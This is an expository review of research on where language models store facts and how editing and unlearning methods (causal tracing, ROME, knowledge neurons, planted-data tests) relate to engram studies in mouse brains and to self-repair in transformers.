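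Even a part that passes both tests may store nothing. A rabbit's learned blink needs the motor nuclei that close the eyelid, and stimulating those nuclei should make any rabbit blink, trained or not. Researchers can detect such parts with a control like Liu and colleagues' unshocked mice. In a language model, they can activate the same neurons in a copy that never learned about Velmora. If that copy also answers "Tarn", the neurons may only promote the word.

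Activations copied into part of a language model from another run may already contain the answer. The blue light was the same for every mouse and carried no information about box B, so the link between the box and the fear had to come from the mouse's own brain. Setting the chosen neurons to a fixed level is closer to what the light did, and copying weights tests more directly whether those weights store the fact.

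## Locating a fact inside a language model

The best-known method for finding a fact in a language model is causal tracing, which copies activations from one run into another. Meng, Bau and colleagues used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to argue that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers store facts, then built a method for rewriting them there. Later experiments confirmed that the rewriting can change a model's answers, but gave good reason to doubt that tracing shows where a particular fact is stored.

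### Causal tracing on one prompt

*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, by Peter Hase and colleagues, includes a trace of the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". A trace requires running the model in three ways.

1. **Clean run.** The model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher saves all its activations. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923.
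2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" fell to 0.001.
3. **Restored run.** The researcher adds the noise again, but at one token and one layer puts back the activation from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

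The effect score for that token and layer is the probability gained:

effect = *P*(Seattle, restored) − *P*(Seattle, corrupted)

If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.401, for example, the effect would be 0.4, or about 43% of the probability lost to the noise. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a map of where restoring a clean activation recovers the answer. Researchers often restore several neighbouring layers at once, because restoring only one may have too small an effect.

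Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the running vector at the last token of the name, in layer 15, regained 8.7 points. Restoring only the output of feed-forward blocks at that token regained up to 6.6 points, and restoring only the attention output regained 1.6. The averaged map had another peak at the last token of the prompt, near the top of the model, where attention mattered more. This second peak is unsurprising because the model is about to answer there.

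Meng and colleagues then restored a clean vector but kept the later feed-forward blocks at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring vectors from the lowest layers no longer recovered the answer, while restoring vectors from higher layers still did. The feed-forward blocks in between must therefore process the name in a way that the answer depends on. Meng and colleagues proposed that these blocks recall facts about the subject and that attention later copies the right fact to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well.

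A restored vector contains everything the lower layers have added to it. If restoring a clean vector in layer 15 makes the model answer "Seattle" again, the fact may still have entered in layer 5, much as the red nucleus of a trained rabbit carries a signal that comes from the interpositus. Holding the feed-forward blocks in their corrupted state partly solves this problem, but Meng and colleagues drew their conclusion from averages over many facts.

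### Rewriting a fact with ROME

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the second matrix of a single feed-forward block. It treats this matrix, *W*, as a store of keys and values. A key *k* is the pattern of activity across the block's hidden neurons when the model processes the last token of a name. The value *v* is the vector the block adds to the running vector, so *Wk* ≈ *v* for every pair in the store. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris takes three steps.

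1. **Find the key.** The researcher places 50 short random texts before "Space Needle", records the hidden activity at the end of the name each time, and averages the results. This gives *k*\*.
2. **Find the new value.** The researcher searches for a vector *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the block's output at that token. The search includes a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a", because the same key also serves other facts about the tower.
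3. **Change the matrix.** The new matrix *Ŵ* is

*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

*C* = *KKᵀ*, where the columns of *K* are keys from ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from Wikipedia as a measure of which patterns of hidden activity are common. *C*⁻¹ is its inverse, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. *v*\* − *Wk*\* is the difference between the new value and the old matrix's output, and Λ is that difference divided by a single number. Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k*\* cancels the division and gives exactly *v*\*. The edit is "rank-one" because the added matrix is one column multiplied by one row.

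Editing the fact stored for one name can also change what is stored for others. Suppose *C* is the identity matrix, so that *C*⁻¹ has no effect, and the Space Needle has the key (1, 0). A name with the key (0, 1) keeps its old value because the two keys have nothing in common, while a name with the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the change. In practice, *C*⁻¹ steers the edit away from patterns that many other names share.

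Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The new answer became more probable than the old one in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the correct answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer instead scored 87.9% on reworded prompts but only 40.4% on similar subjects. These tests are lenient because the model only has to rank one answer above another. But some edits also had plausible effects on the text the model generated. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, and it did not start describing the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor.

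Edits generalised best at the last token of the name and in the middle layers, where the average trace was also strong. Meng and colleagues took this match as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

### Tracing results and edit success, fact by fact

Two averages can match even if tracing tells us nothing about individual facts. If the trace for one fact peaks in layer 20, then under the storage hypothesis, editing that fact should work especially well there. Hase and colleagues tested this prediction on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, could complete correctly. Many traces peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range editors usually change, including some in layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20.

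They edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers, always starting from the original model. If *p* is the probability of the new, false answer, they defined success as the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

edit success = (*p* after − *p* before) / (1 − *p* before)

They compared this with the share of the lost probability that tracing had restored at the same layer. In layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse where tracing found more of the fact. In most other layers it was close to zero. They also calculated how much of the variation in edit success each factor could explain:

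| Information used to predict edit success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. The 94.7% probably reflects mostly the failure in the last layer. But the finding also held for other editing methods, where success varied more, and for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, reworded prompts and similar subjects.

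The researchers also tried four other editing tasks, in case inserting a false fact was the wrong comparison. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the five tasks were:

| Task | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" more probable |
| Tracing reversal | Make the answer from the corrupted run more probable |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable |
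| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more probable when the name is noisy |

Across all tasks and four editing methods, the choice of layer and the tracing result together explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer alone. The relationship between tracing and editing success was clearest in fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input as tracing. Even there, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than following the trace. Tracing was almost no help with fact erasure, the task closest to unlearning. The experiments covered only short English prompts and models of up to six billion weights, so larger models could differ.

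### Why a fact can change far from its trace

One explanation is that tracing finds a step in retrieval. It shows where the activations contain enough information to produce the answer, not which weights supplied that information. Hase and colleagues favour this explanation and think tracing remains useful. For example, tracing revealed the importance of the last token of the name, and ROME works better there than at other tokens.

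A complementary explanation is that an edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it. Each layer adds to the running vector, so one layer's contribution can outweigh another's. Suppose layer 17 adds 3 units in favour of "Seattle", and an edit makes layer 6 add 8 units in favour of "Paris". The final vector favours "Paris" by 5 units, although layer 17 is unchanged. ROME is well suited to producing such an override because its second step searches for any vector that changes the answer.

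Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They found this surprising, because later layers need the right input from earlier ones. Lad and colleagues' experiments make it less surprising, since swapping neighbouring middle layers did little harm.

The noise may also be partly responsible. A model normally never processes a name with random numbers added to its vectors, and its later layers may respond differently to a restored activation when the name has been altered this way. This fits the slightly better result for fact forcing, but the improvement was so small that noise can't be the main reason for the mismatch.

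Salehjahromi and colleagues propose studying how old and updated associations compete inside a model. If "Seattle" still appears in the edited model's activations before "Paris" replaces it, the edit has probably overridden the old fact but left it in the weights.

### Knowledge neurons

Damai Dai and colleagues made a more specific claim in 2022. They argued that between two and five feed-forward neurons could account for a fact, and called them knowledge neurons. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, examined the claim and gave the score used to find these neurons:

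score = *w̄* ∫₀¹ (∂*P*(*γw̄*)/∂*w*) d*γ*

Here *w̄* is the neuron's normal activation, *P* is the probability of the right answer, and *γ* gradually scales the activation from zero to its normal level. The integral adds up how strongly *P* changes with the activation along the way. If all other neurons stay fixed, the total is *P*(*w̄*) − *P*(0), the probability lost by setting that neuron to zero.

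The search keeps neurons that score high across many prompts. Niu and colleagues adjusted the cut-off until two to five neurons were left, so the small number is partly a result of the procedure.

They applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". The search identified the plural neuron for every noun they paired with "these" or "those", and setting it to zero made plural words such as "several" and "both" less probable. It also made "scattered" less probable, although that word can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron seems to reflect, at least in part, which words usually occur together rather than a strict rule of grammar.

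Switching off the neurons rarely changed the model's choice. In four grammar tests, the share of correct choices fell by at most 5.2 percentage points. In earlier tests on facts, the knowledge-neuron method made between 1.66% and 47.86% of the intended changes, depending on the model and dataset. The neurons evidently influence the answer, but the rest of the network usually determines it.

Niu and colleagues also tested ROME by rewording the subject. After an edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". When they edited the model to give Rome as the capital of Canada, it answered "Rome" to the original wording but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". They conclude that feed-forward blocks store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

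The toothache result is strong evidence that this edit was tied to particular words. The reversed question is weaker evidence, because Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that ROME changes a fact in only one direction, and a model may store the two directions separately. Whether such one-way associations count as "knowledge" depends on the definition, but under any definition, a developer who needs to remove an address has to deal with every association that can produce it.

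### Tests with planted information

Localization methods are hard to check because nobody knows where a model stores an ordinary fact. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) avoided this problem by inserting new information at known locations. They used definitions of things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each definition, they chose a random 0.1% or 1% of a model's feed-forward neurons and trained only the output weights of those neurons until the model had memorised the text. They then tested whether five localization methods could find the chosen neurons.

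They also tested the methods on passages that models had memorised during their original training. The true locations were unknown, so they switched off the neurons that each method selected and measured how much less of the passage the model could reproduce. A good method should reduce recall of the target passage but not of other memorised passages. The table shows results for Pythia-2.8B when each method could select 0.5% of the neurons in each layer.

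| Method | Share of planted neurons found (0.1% planted) | Fall in accuracy on the target passage | Fall in accuracy on other memorised passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete: learns which few neurons to leave on | 86.7% | 53.2 points | 10.5 points |
| Slimming: the same, with gradual settings | 73.9% | 45.1 points | 7.0 points |
| Activations: picks the neurons that contribute most | 52.5% | 25.5 points | 6.1 points |
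| Integrated gradients: the knowledge-neuron approach | 30.2% | 30.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Zero-out: switches off one neuron at a time | 26.6% | 25.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Random choice | 0.5% | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

All five methods did far better than chance. The two that learned settings for many neurons together were best at finding planted information. Switching off one neuron at a time found only about a quarter of it, perhaps because other neurons could compensate.

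The methods that erased the most also did the most damage elsewhere. Hard Concrete reduced accuracy on the target passage about five times as much as on other passages, whereas integrated gradients reduced it about 14 times as much. Much of the damage was to related passages. In GPT-2 XL, erasing one postal address also reduced accuracy on others, and similar confusion occurred between poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues could not tell whether the methods had picked the wrong neurons or the model uses the same neurons for related passages.

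Planted information may be easier to find than ordinary memories, because the training forced a whole definition into a few neurons. The study also looked only at feed-forward neurons and at passages memorised almost word for word. A model may store such passages differently from a fact it can express in many ways.

A newer paper, *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), avoids some of these limits and directly tests whether unlearning methods change the right weights. The researchers planted personal details of 1,200 invented people in models with one and seven billion weights. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, including attention weights. Training on text about a person could change only the weights for that person's group, while training on ordinary text could change them all. Unlike Chang and colleagues,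 they mixed the planted material with billions of tokens of ordinary text, so the models kept their general abilities.

The researchers then used current unlearning methods to remove three of the groups. The models mostly stopped giving the private details, but the methods were highly imprecise in which weights they changed, and attacks could bring the details back. When the researchers supplied the correct locations, even a simple unlearning method erased the details thoroughly and resisted the attacks. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) also presents locating the relevant mechanism first as a way to make both removal and editing more robust.

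The results from *LACUNA* are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. An edit in the wrong place can still change a model's answers, so testing those answers will not reveal the mistake. An attack on the edited model is more likely to reveal it. Location therefore seems to matter much more for removing knowledge than for replacing an answer. However, Boglioni and colleagues knew the correct weights only because they had chosen them, and a fact learned in ordinary training may not be confined to any small set of weights.

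### AI Engram

Kwon and colleagues, whose formula for separating overlapping concepts came up earlier, derived it from four criteria that neuroscientists use for engrams. Let *X*⁺ be a matrix's inputs when the text concerns the target and *X*⁻ its inputs otherwise. *W*₀ is the matrix before learning, *W*₁ is the matrix afterwards, and Δ*W* is the difference. The aim is to find the part *W*⁺ that belongs to the target. Kwon and colleagues turned the criteria into these conditions:

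- **Specificity:** *W*⁺ has no effect on other inputs, so *W*⁺*X*⁻ = 0.
- **Reactivation:** the comparison uses the matrix's internal output, not the model's final answer.
- **Sufficiency:** adding *W*⁺ to the untrained matrix gives the trained response, so (*W*₀ + *W*⁺)*X*⁺ = *W*₁*X*⁺.
- **Necessity:** subtracting *W*⁺ from the trained matrix gives the untrained response, so (*W*₁ − *W*⁺)*X*⁺ = *W*₀*X*⁺.

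For a single matrix, the conditions for sufficiency and necessity are the same equation, *W*⁺*X*⁺ = Δ*WX*⁺, so a part that meets one also meets the other, and the second test adds no evidence. Silencing and reactivating cells in a mouse, by contrast, are separate experiments that can have different outcomes. The two tests can also give different results for the whole model.

It is usually impossible to satisfy all the conditions exactly, because the target shares directions with other inputs. The best compromise minimises the total error:

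‖(*W*⁺ − Δ*W*)*X*⁺‖² + ‖*W*⁺*X*⁻‖²

The solution is *W*⁺ = Δ*W* Σ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†, where Σ⁺ = *X*⁺*X*⁺ᵀ and Σ⁻ = *X*⁻*X*⁻ᵀ. Kwon and colleagues then treat the untrained matrix as zero, so Δ*W* becomes the full trained matrix *W*, which gives the earlier formula.

Suppose there are only two input directions. The target's squared activity is 4 in the first and 1 in the second, so Σ⁺ = diag(4, 1). For other inputs it is 0 and 9, so Σ⁻ = diag(0, 9). The formula assigns the target 4/(4 + 0) = 100% of the first direction and 1/(1 + 9) = 10% of the second. Subtracting *W*⁺ therefore removes the matrix's entire response to the first direction and a tenth of its response to the second. Other inputs lose a tenth of their response, and the target keeps 90% of its response in the second direction, which it shares with them. If the edit were not allowed to affect other inputs at all, it would have to leave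 the second direction unchanged.

On the benchmark of invented authors, the method almost eliminated exact memorisation. It was less successful on privacy, where a score of 1 means that four statistical attacks can't distinguish the unlearned model from a control never trained on the authors. The table compares the method with three others that train a model away from its original answers.

| Method | Memorisation removed | General usefulness | Privacy | Overall |
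|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Engram | 0.963 | 0.926 | 0.645 | 0.818 |
| AltPO | 0.925 | 0.986 | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| SimNPO | 0.944 | 0.971 | 0.923 | 0.945 |
| NPO | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.948 | 0.944 |

AI Engram has the best score for removing memorised answers but by far the worst for privacy, so it leaves signs that the model once learned about the authors or that someone removed that knowledge. Its main advantage is that it took only about two minutes and roughly a thirtieth of the computation the other methods need. Kwon and colleagues did not test whether the model could quickly relearn the information, so their results don't show whether the method erased the knowledge or made it harder to reach.

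Kwon and colleagues tested which matrices mattered. Changing only the query and key matrices, which determine what the model attends to, and the gate matrices, which control the feed-forward neurons, worked as well as changing every matrix. Leaving those three types out reduced the overall score from 0.819 to 0.238. They conclude that the memory is in these matrices. But the query and key matrices could also be part of the route to a memory, and Nief and colleagues traced particular facts to late feed-forward blocks, not attention. The two studies used different models and facts, but their disagreement is a good reason not to treat the query and key matrices as a store.

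The name "AI Engram" is also questionable, because the method uses the whole trained matrix, not just the change that learning made to it. When Kwon and colleagues used the change from training on the authors instead, the overall score fell to 0.446 and much of the exact memorisation remained. They attribute this to errors that build up because each edited layer alters the input to the next. They acknowledge that their method identifies a working part of the finished model and does not reconstruct what the model learned about the target. The method is therefore a promising way to control a memory, but weaker evidence about where training stored it.

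### Neurons, directions and single weights

These methods also differ in what they look for. The knowledge-neuron approach looks for individual neurons. ROME's keys are patterns across all the neurons in a block, and AI Engram divides up directions in the input to a matrix. *LACUNA* assigns knowledge to individual weights, a finer division than neurons.

The choice between targeting whole neurons and targeting individual weights can determine whether a clean removal is possible. A neuron with 2,000 eligible weights in *LACUNA* would have about 100 assigned to each of the six groups, so switching it off would damage all six. No selection of whole neurons could isolate one group. If a neuron has a single function, switching it off is simple and the result is easy to interpret. The plural neuron in BERT is fairly close to this case, but its effect on "scattered" shows that even a neuron with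 an obvious role may do something slightly different from what its label suggests.

Ordinary training does not assign facts to any particular kind of unit, so the best kind to target may vary between facts and between models. A researcher could compare neurons, directions and single weights by removing the same fact through each, adjusting each removal until the model loses the same amount of the target fact, and then measuring the damage to closely related facts. Without that adjustment, a method can look precise only because it removed less.

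## Looking for other copies of the knowledge

If a researcher removes the weights that seem to hold a fact and the model still gives the right answer, the search may have picked the wrong weights. Or the model may have another way to produce the fact. Researchers often call this redundancy, but the word covers at least four situations:

- Duplicate traces: learning leaves several traces at once, and any one of them is enough for recall.
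- Substitute structures: one structure normally learns a task, but another can learn it if that structure is missing.
- Takeover: after damage to the usual pathway, another pathway begins to produce a response the animal had already learned.
- Moving traces: a memory depends on different cells or connections as it gets older.

An experiment that detects one of these can easily miss the others.

### Two routes to one memory

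Suppose a memory has two routes, A and B, and either is enough for recall.

| Routes removed | Recall | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 points |
| A | 100% | 0 points |
| B | 100% | 0 points |
| A and B | 0% | 100 points |

An experimenter who removes one route at a time will give both a score of zero, the same score as tissue that has nothing to do with the memory. The single tests miss an amount called the interaction:

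interaction = loss(A and B) − loss(A) − loss(B) = 100 − 0 − 0 = 100 points

With three routes, removing any two would also look harmless. If the experimenter instead starts with two routes, both removed, and puts one back, recall rises from 0% to 100%, so each route gets the highest possible score.

This logic explains some of Lashley's null results. If two of ten equal cortical areas each hold a copy of a rat's memory of the maze, a lesion that destroys two areas at random will hit both copies in only 1 rat out of 45. Even destroying half the cortex will abolish the memory in only 22% of rats. An experimenter who made small lesions all over the cortex would find almost no effect anywhere, even though the memory was stored in two specific areas.

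But two complete routes can't explain the steady rise in errors. In Lashley and Wiley's study, rats that had lost 10% to 19% of their cortex made more than four times as many errors as normal rats when learning a maze. If either of two areas had been enough, nearly all of those rats should have learned normally. Small parietal lesions also did harm in Thomas and Weir's study, so that region had no complete substitute. Areas that each contribute a little fit these results better than full duplicates do.

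### Many regions for one fear memory

In *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, Dheeraj Roy and colleagues searched for traces of a single fear memory throughout the mouse brain. They counted active cells in 247 regions in three groups of seven to ten mice. One group had stayed in their home cages, one had learned to fear a box, and one had recalled that fear a day after learning it. In 117 regions, both learning and recall activated significantly more cells than staying in the home cage.

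They then labelled the cells active during learning in 12 regions and stimulated them with light in a harmless box, using 11 mice per group. In nine regions, including CA1, the amygdala and parts of the thalamus, this made the mice freeze. It did not cause freezing in the visual cortex, the touch cortex or one other part of the thalamus. Nor did stimulating randomly labelled cells in the newly identified regions.

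Next, the researchers used a drug to activate labelled cells in several regions at once. Mice froze more when the drug activated CA1 and the amygdala than when it activated CA1 alone, and still more when it also activated part of the thalamus. Adding a fourth region made no difference. With three or four regions activated, the mice froze about as much as they did in the box where they had received shocks.

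Activating CA1 alone produced only partial recall, and silencing the labelled cells in either CA1 or the amygdala impaired recall in the original box. If every region held a complete copy of the memory, activating one should have produced full recall, and silencing one should have done no harm. The regions are therefore unlikely to hold duplicates, and may hold complementary parts of the memory. They are also not independent, since stimulating the CA1 cells increased activity in the amygdala and four other regions. A region could therefore make a mouse freeze by activating others, without having a trace of its own.

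### Learning without the hippocampus

A hippocampal lesion can erase a rodent's learned fear of a box. *Network supporting contextual fear learning after dorsal hippocampal damage has increased dependence on retrosplenial cortex* points out that a rodent can often still learn the fear if it loses its hippocampus before training. Other structures can evidently support this learning, but they can't have kept a usable copy of the memory while the hippocampus was working, or the rodent trained before the lesion would have remembered.

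In *Prefrontal Microcircuit Underlies Contextual Learning After Hippocampal Loss* (2013), Moriel Zelikowsky and colleagues identified two of these structures, the prelimbic and infralimbic cortices, which are neighbouring areas at the front of the brain. Rats with damage to the upper part of the hippocampus needed these areas to compensate for the loss. The substitutes usually learn less efficiently. According to *Neuronal Ensembles Organize Activity to Generate Contextual Memory*, animals without a hippocampus need more shocks or training sessions. They may also learn something different about the box, so even if they freeze as much as intact animals, that is weak evidence that they have the same memory.

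### Brief and prolonged silencing

Studies using lesions and drugs had suggested that a rodent's fear of a box stops depending on the hippocampus within weeks. In *Dynamics of retrieval strategies for remote memories* (2011), Goshen, Brodsky and colleagues tested this by silencing CA1, part of the hippocampus, with light, which acts much faster than a drug. Mice could not recall a four-week-old fear when CA1 was silenced briefly during the test, but they could when it was silenced for about as long as a drug would silence it.

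They concluded that recall of an old memory normally uses the hippocampus but can shift to other structures. The mice received no new shocks that could have retaught them the fear, so the other structures must already have had access to the information needed for recall. The experiments also showed that the anterior cingulate cortex, at the front of the brain, matters for old memories, and that CA1 helps to activate it.

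Otchy and colleagues' work on birdsong suggests another explanation. The sudden loss of CA1 activity may have briefly disabled another region that could otherwise have recalled the memory on its own. In that case, recalling the old memory never required information from CA1, and prolonged silencing only gave the disabled region time to recover. The two tests by themselves can't rule this out.

The age of the memory matters too. *Tracking the Time-Dependent Role of the Hippocampus in Memory Recall Using DREADDs* describes an experiment in which a drug silenced hippocampal cells for a longer period. This blocked recall of fear memories that were one or two days old, but not those that were seven weeks old. At four weeks, it affected only some of the mice. Giving the brain more time therefore did not restore recall of a young memory, presumably because no other route was available yet. But the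 evidence on old memories is mixed. *Role of the hippocampus in systems consolidation of remote fear memory* cites some experiments in which hippocampal lesions spared them and others in which lesions impaired them.

### Memories that change with age

Systems consolidation is the gradual reorganisation of a memory across brain circuits. It may involve a shift from the hippocampus to the cortex, changes within the hippocampus, or both.

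Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Consolidation Reorganizes Hippocampal Engram Circuitry*, followed the connections between labelled cells in mice. Golbabaei, Coelho and colleagues (2025), in *Neurogenesis-dependent transformation of hippocampal memory traces during systems consolidation*, describe changes in these connections from their laboratory's earlier work. Over time, the connections from labelled cells in CA3 to those in CA1 increased, while labelled cells in the dentate gyrus made fewer contacts with cells that inhibit CA3. Labelled cells then also became active in a similar box where the mouse had never received a shock, and the mouse feared that box too. Preventing the growth of new hippocampal neurons stopped this reorganisation, and promoting their growth sped it up.

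Golbabaei and colleagues created false memories in mice to compare the hippocampus with the prelimbic cortex. They labelled cells in one of the two regions while the mice explored box A, then activated those cells while shocking the mice in box C. Two days later, mice with labelled hippocampal cells froze much more in A than in an unfamiliar box, B. After 14 days they froze about equally in both. Mice with labelled prelimbic cells froze in both boxes at both times. A memory can therefore lose detail within the hippocampus without having to move to the cortex.

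Other cells become important only later. *A Critical Time Window of Neocortex Modulation for Remote Fear Memory* describes labelling prelimbic cells active 18 hours after fear training. On day 14, silencing these cells reduced freezing, and activating them in a new box increased it. Neither effect appeared on day 2. A researcher who tested only on day 2 would have concluded that these cells had no part in the memory.

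In a language model, the neurons involved change only during further training, as in Wilam's study.

### Self-repair in language models

Attention layers contain many heads, each moving information between tokens in its own way. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied the task in which this model should complete a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". It measured the gap between the two names' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities.

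Three heads help copy the right name to the output, but removing all three lowered the gap only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined contribution of eight backup heads then rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three main heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. When the researchers removed the main heads but held the backups at their normal outputs, the gap fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response did protect the answer.

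Something similar happens with facts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single layers from a model with seven billion weights as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer could contribute more, and some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches units off during training and that some researchers had suspected was the reason models learn to compensate.

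Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several models as they processed ordinary text. They defined the effect as

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes removing a helpful head improved the model's prediction.

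Some self-repair comes from rescaling. Before scoring the possible answers, a model divides its final vector by a number that depends on the vector's length. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10 and the removed head contributed 0.5 of it. If the removal also makes the vector 2% shorter, the new logit is 9.5 / 0.98 = 9.69, so the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution in many layers.

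### Backups and counterweights

A model can show self-repair without having a second copy of the knowledge. Suppose one component adds 1 unit to the score for "Paris" and a later one reacts by subtracting 0.7, leaving 0.3. If a researcher removes the first component, the later one no longer subtracts anything, so the score falls by only 0.3. Another component seems to have made up the other 0.7, although no other component can supply "Paris".

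Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general comes from responses like this, which are present before any removal. In four models, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the model's judgement of whether a statement was true. They varied the strength of that signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the judgement:

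contribution = own + *γλ*

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the signal, and *γ* is the component's response to it. A straight line fitted the contributions of 68 components, whereas the contribution of a backup that switched on only after a loss would stay flat at first and then rise. Of the 68, 52 had a negative *γ*, so they contributed more as the main signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. They chose components linked to recognisable words such as "true" and tested one task, so their results don't show that all self-repair works this way.

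A component with a negative *γ* can still be a backup route to the right answer if it actively favours that answer once the main component is gone, but not if it only opposes the answer less. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in GPT-2 XL on the task with two names. After they removed ten heads, self-repair amounted to 0.97 logits. Other components' greater support for the right name accounted for 0.51 of this, weaker opposition for 0.32, and rescaling for 0.14.

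Components of undamaged models often oppose each other. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer just added. This pattern develops during training. When they removed a layer's output, the next layer sometimes added something in the same direction instead of opposing it.

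Larger models may compensate less. Gupta and colleagues removed enough heads from six Pythia models to take away 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name. The smallest model, with 410 million weights, compensated for the whole loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, still lost about 0.38 logits. But in this task the name appears in the prompt, and facts stored in the weights may behave differently.

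The choice of measure can also make compensation look larger than it is. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports that removing nine heads from Pythia-1B lowered the correct token's logit by 3.00 but raised the model's overall prediction error by only 0.05. The paper attributes the gap to redundant later pathways. But probabilities depend on the differences between logits, so the error would also have changed little if the logits of competing tokens had fallen by a similar amount.

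### Separate storage by direction and language

A removal can also seem complete because the researcher tests only one of several associations. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on invented statements, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models then failed to answer who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. GPT-4 showed the same asymmetry with real facts about celebrities and their parents. It correctly answered 79% of questions that asked for a celebrity's parent, such as who Tom Cruise's mother is, but only 33% of questions that named the parent and asked for the child.

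If the training text states a fact in both directions, a model may learn two associations. Deleting the association from the Eiffel Tower to Paris could then leave the one from Paris to the tower intact.

Models seem to share some stored knowledge between languages, but not all of it. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) found in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* that larger models were usually more accurate but no more consistent between languages. In a small test, they edited new facts into a model in English. The new answers carried over only to languages in which the model's answers already tended to agree with its English ones. Newer models may share more, but a developer who removes a fact in English still has to test for it in other languages.

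### Immediate and delayed compensation

All the self-repair described above happens while the model processes a single prompt, with its weights unchanged. It works as well on the first prompt after the damage as on the thousandth. Other kinds of compensation need time or training.

| When it appears | Brain | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Possible if another complete route already exists | Later components respond during the same prompt |
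| After minutes or days, without relearning | Mice recall an old fear during prolonged silencing of CA1 | None while the weights stay fixed |
| After new learning | Rats without a hippocampus learn to fear a box | Brief training repairs a model that has lost some of its layers |

### Testing combinations

Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and about nine quadrillion sets of 11, the number of main and backup heads in Gong's experiment. In mice, even testing every pair is infeasible, because Roy's 117 candidate regions, with 11 mice and 11 controls for each pair, would require nearly 150,000 animals.

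Gong and colleagues avoid most of this work by starting from a known set of important heads. They measure the effect of removing each other head twice, once with the known set in place and once without it:

score = effect of removal without the known set − effect of removal with it

A dormant backup gets a high score because it matters only when the known set is gone. A head that is irrelevant, or equally important with and without the known set, scores about zero. The method needs only 284 measurements for the 141 remaining heads. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

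This method requires a starting set, which single removals won't provide if two routes are equally good. A researcher could then look for one sufficient route at a time:

1. Remove components in small groups, and restore any group whose loss makes the model fail. Continue until the model needs everything that is left.
2. Restore the whole model and remove only the components found in step 1.
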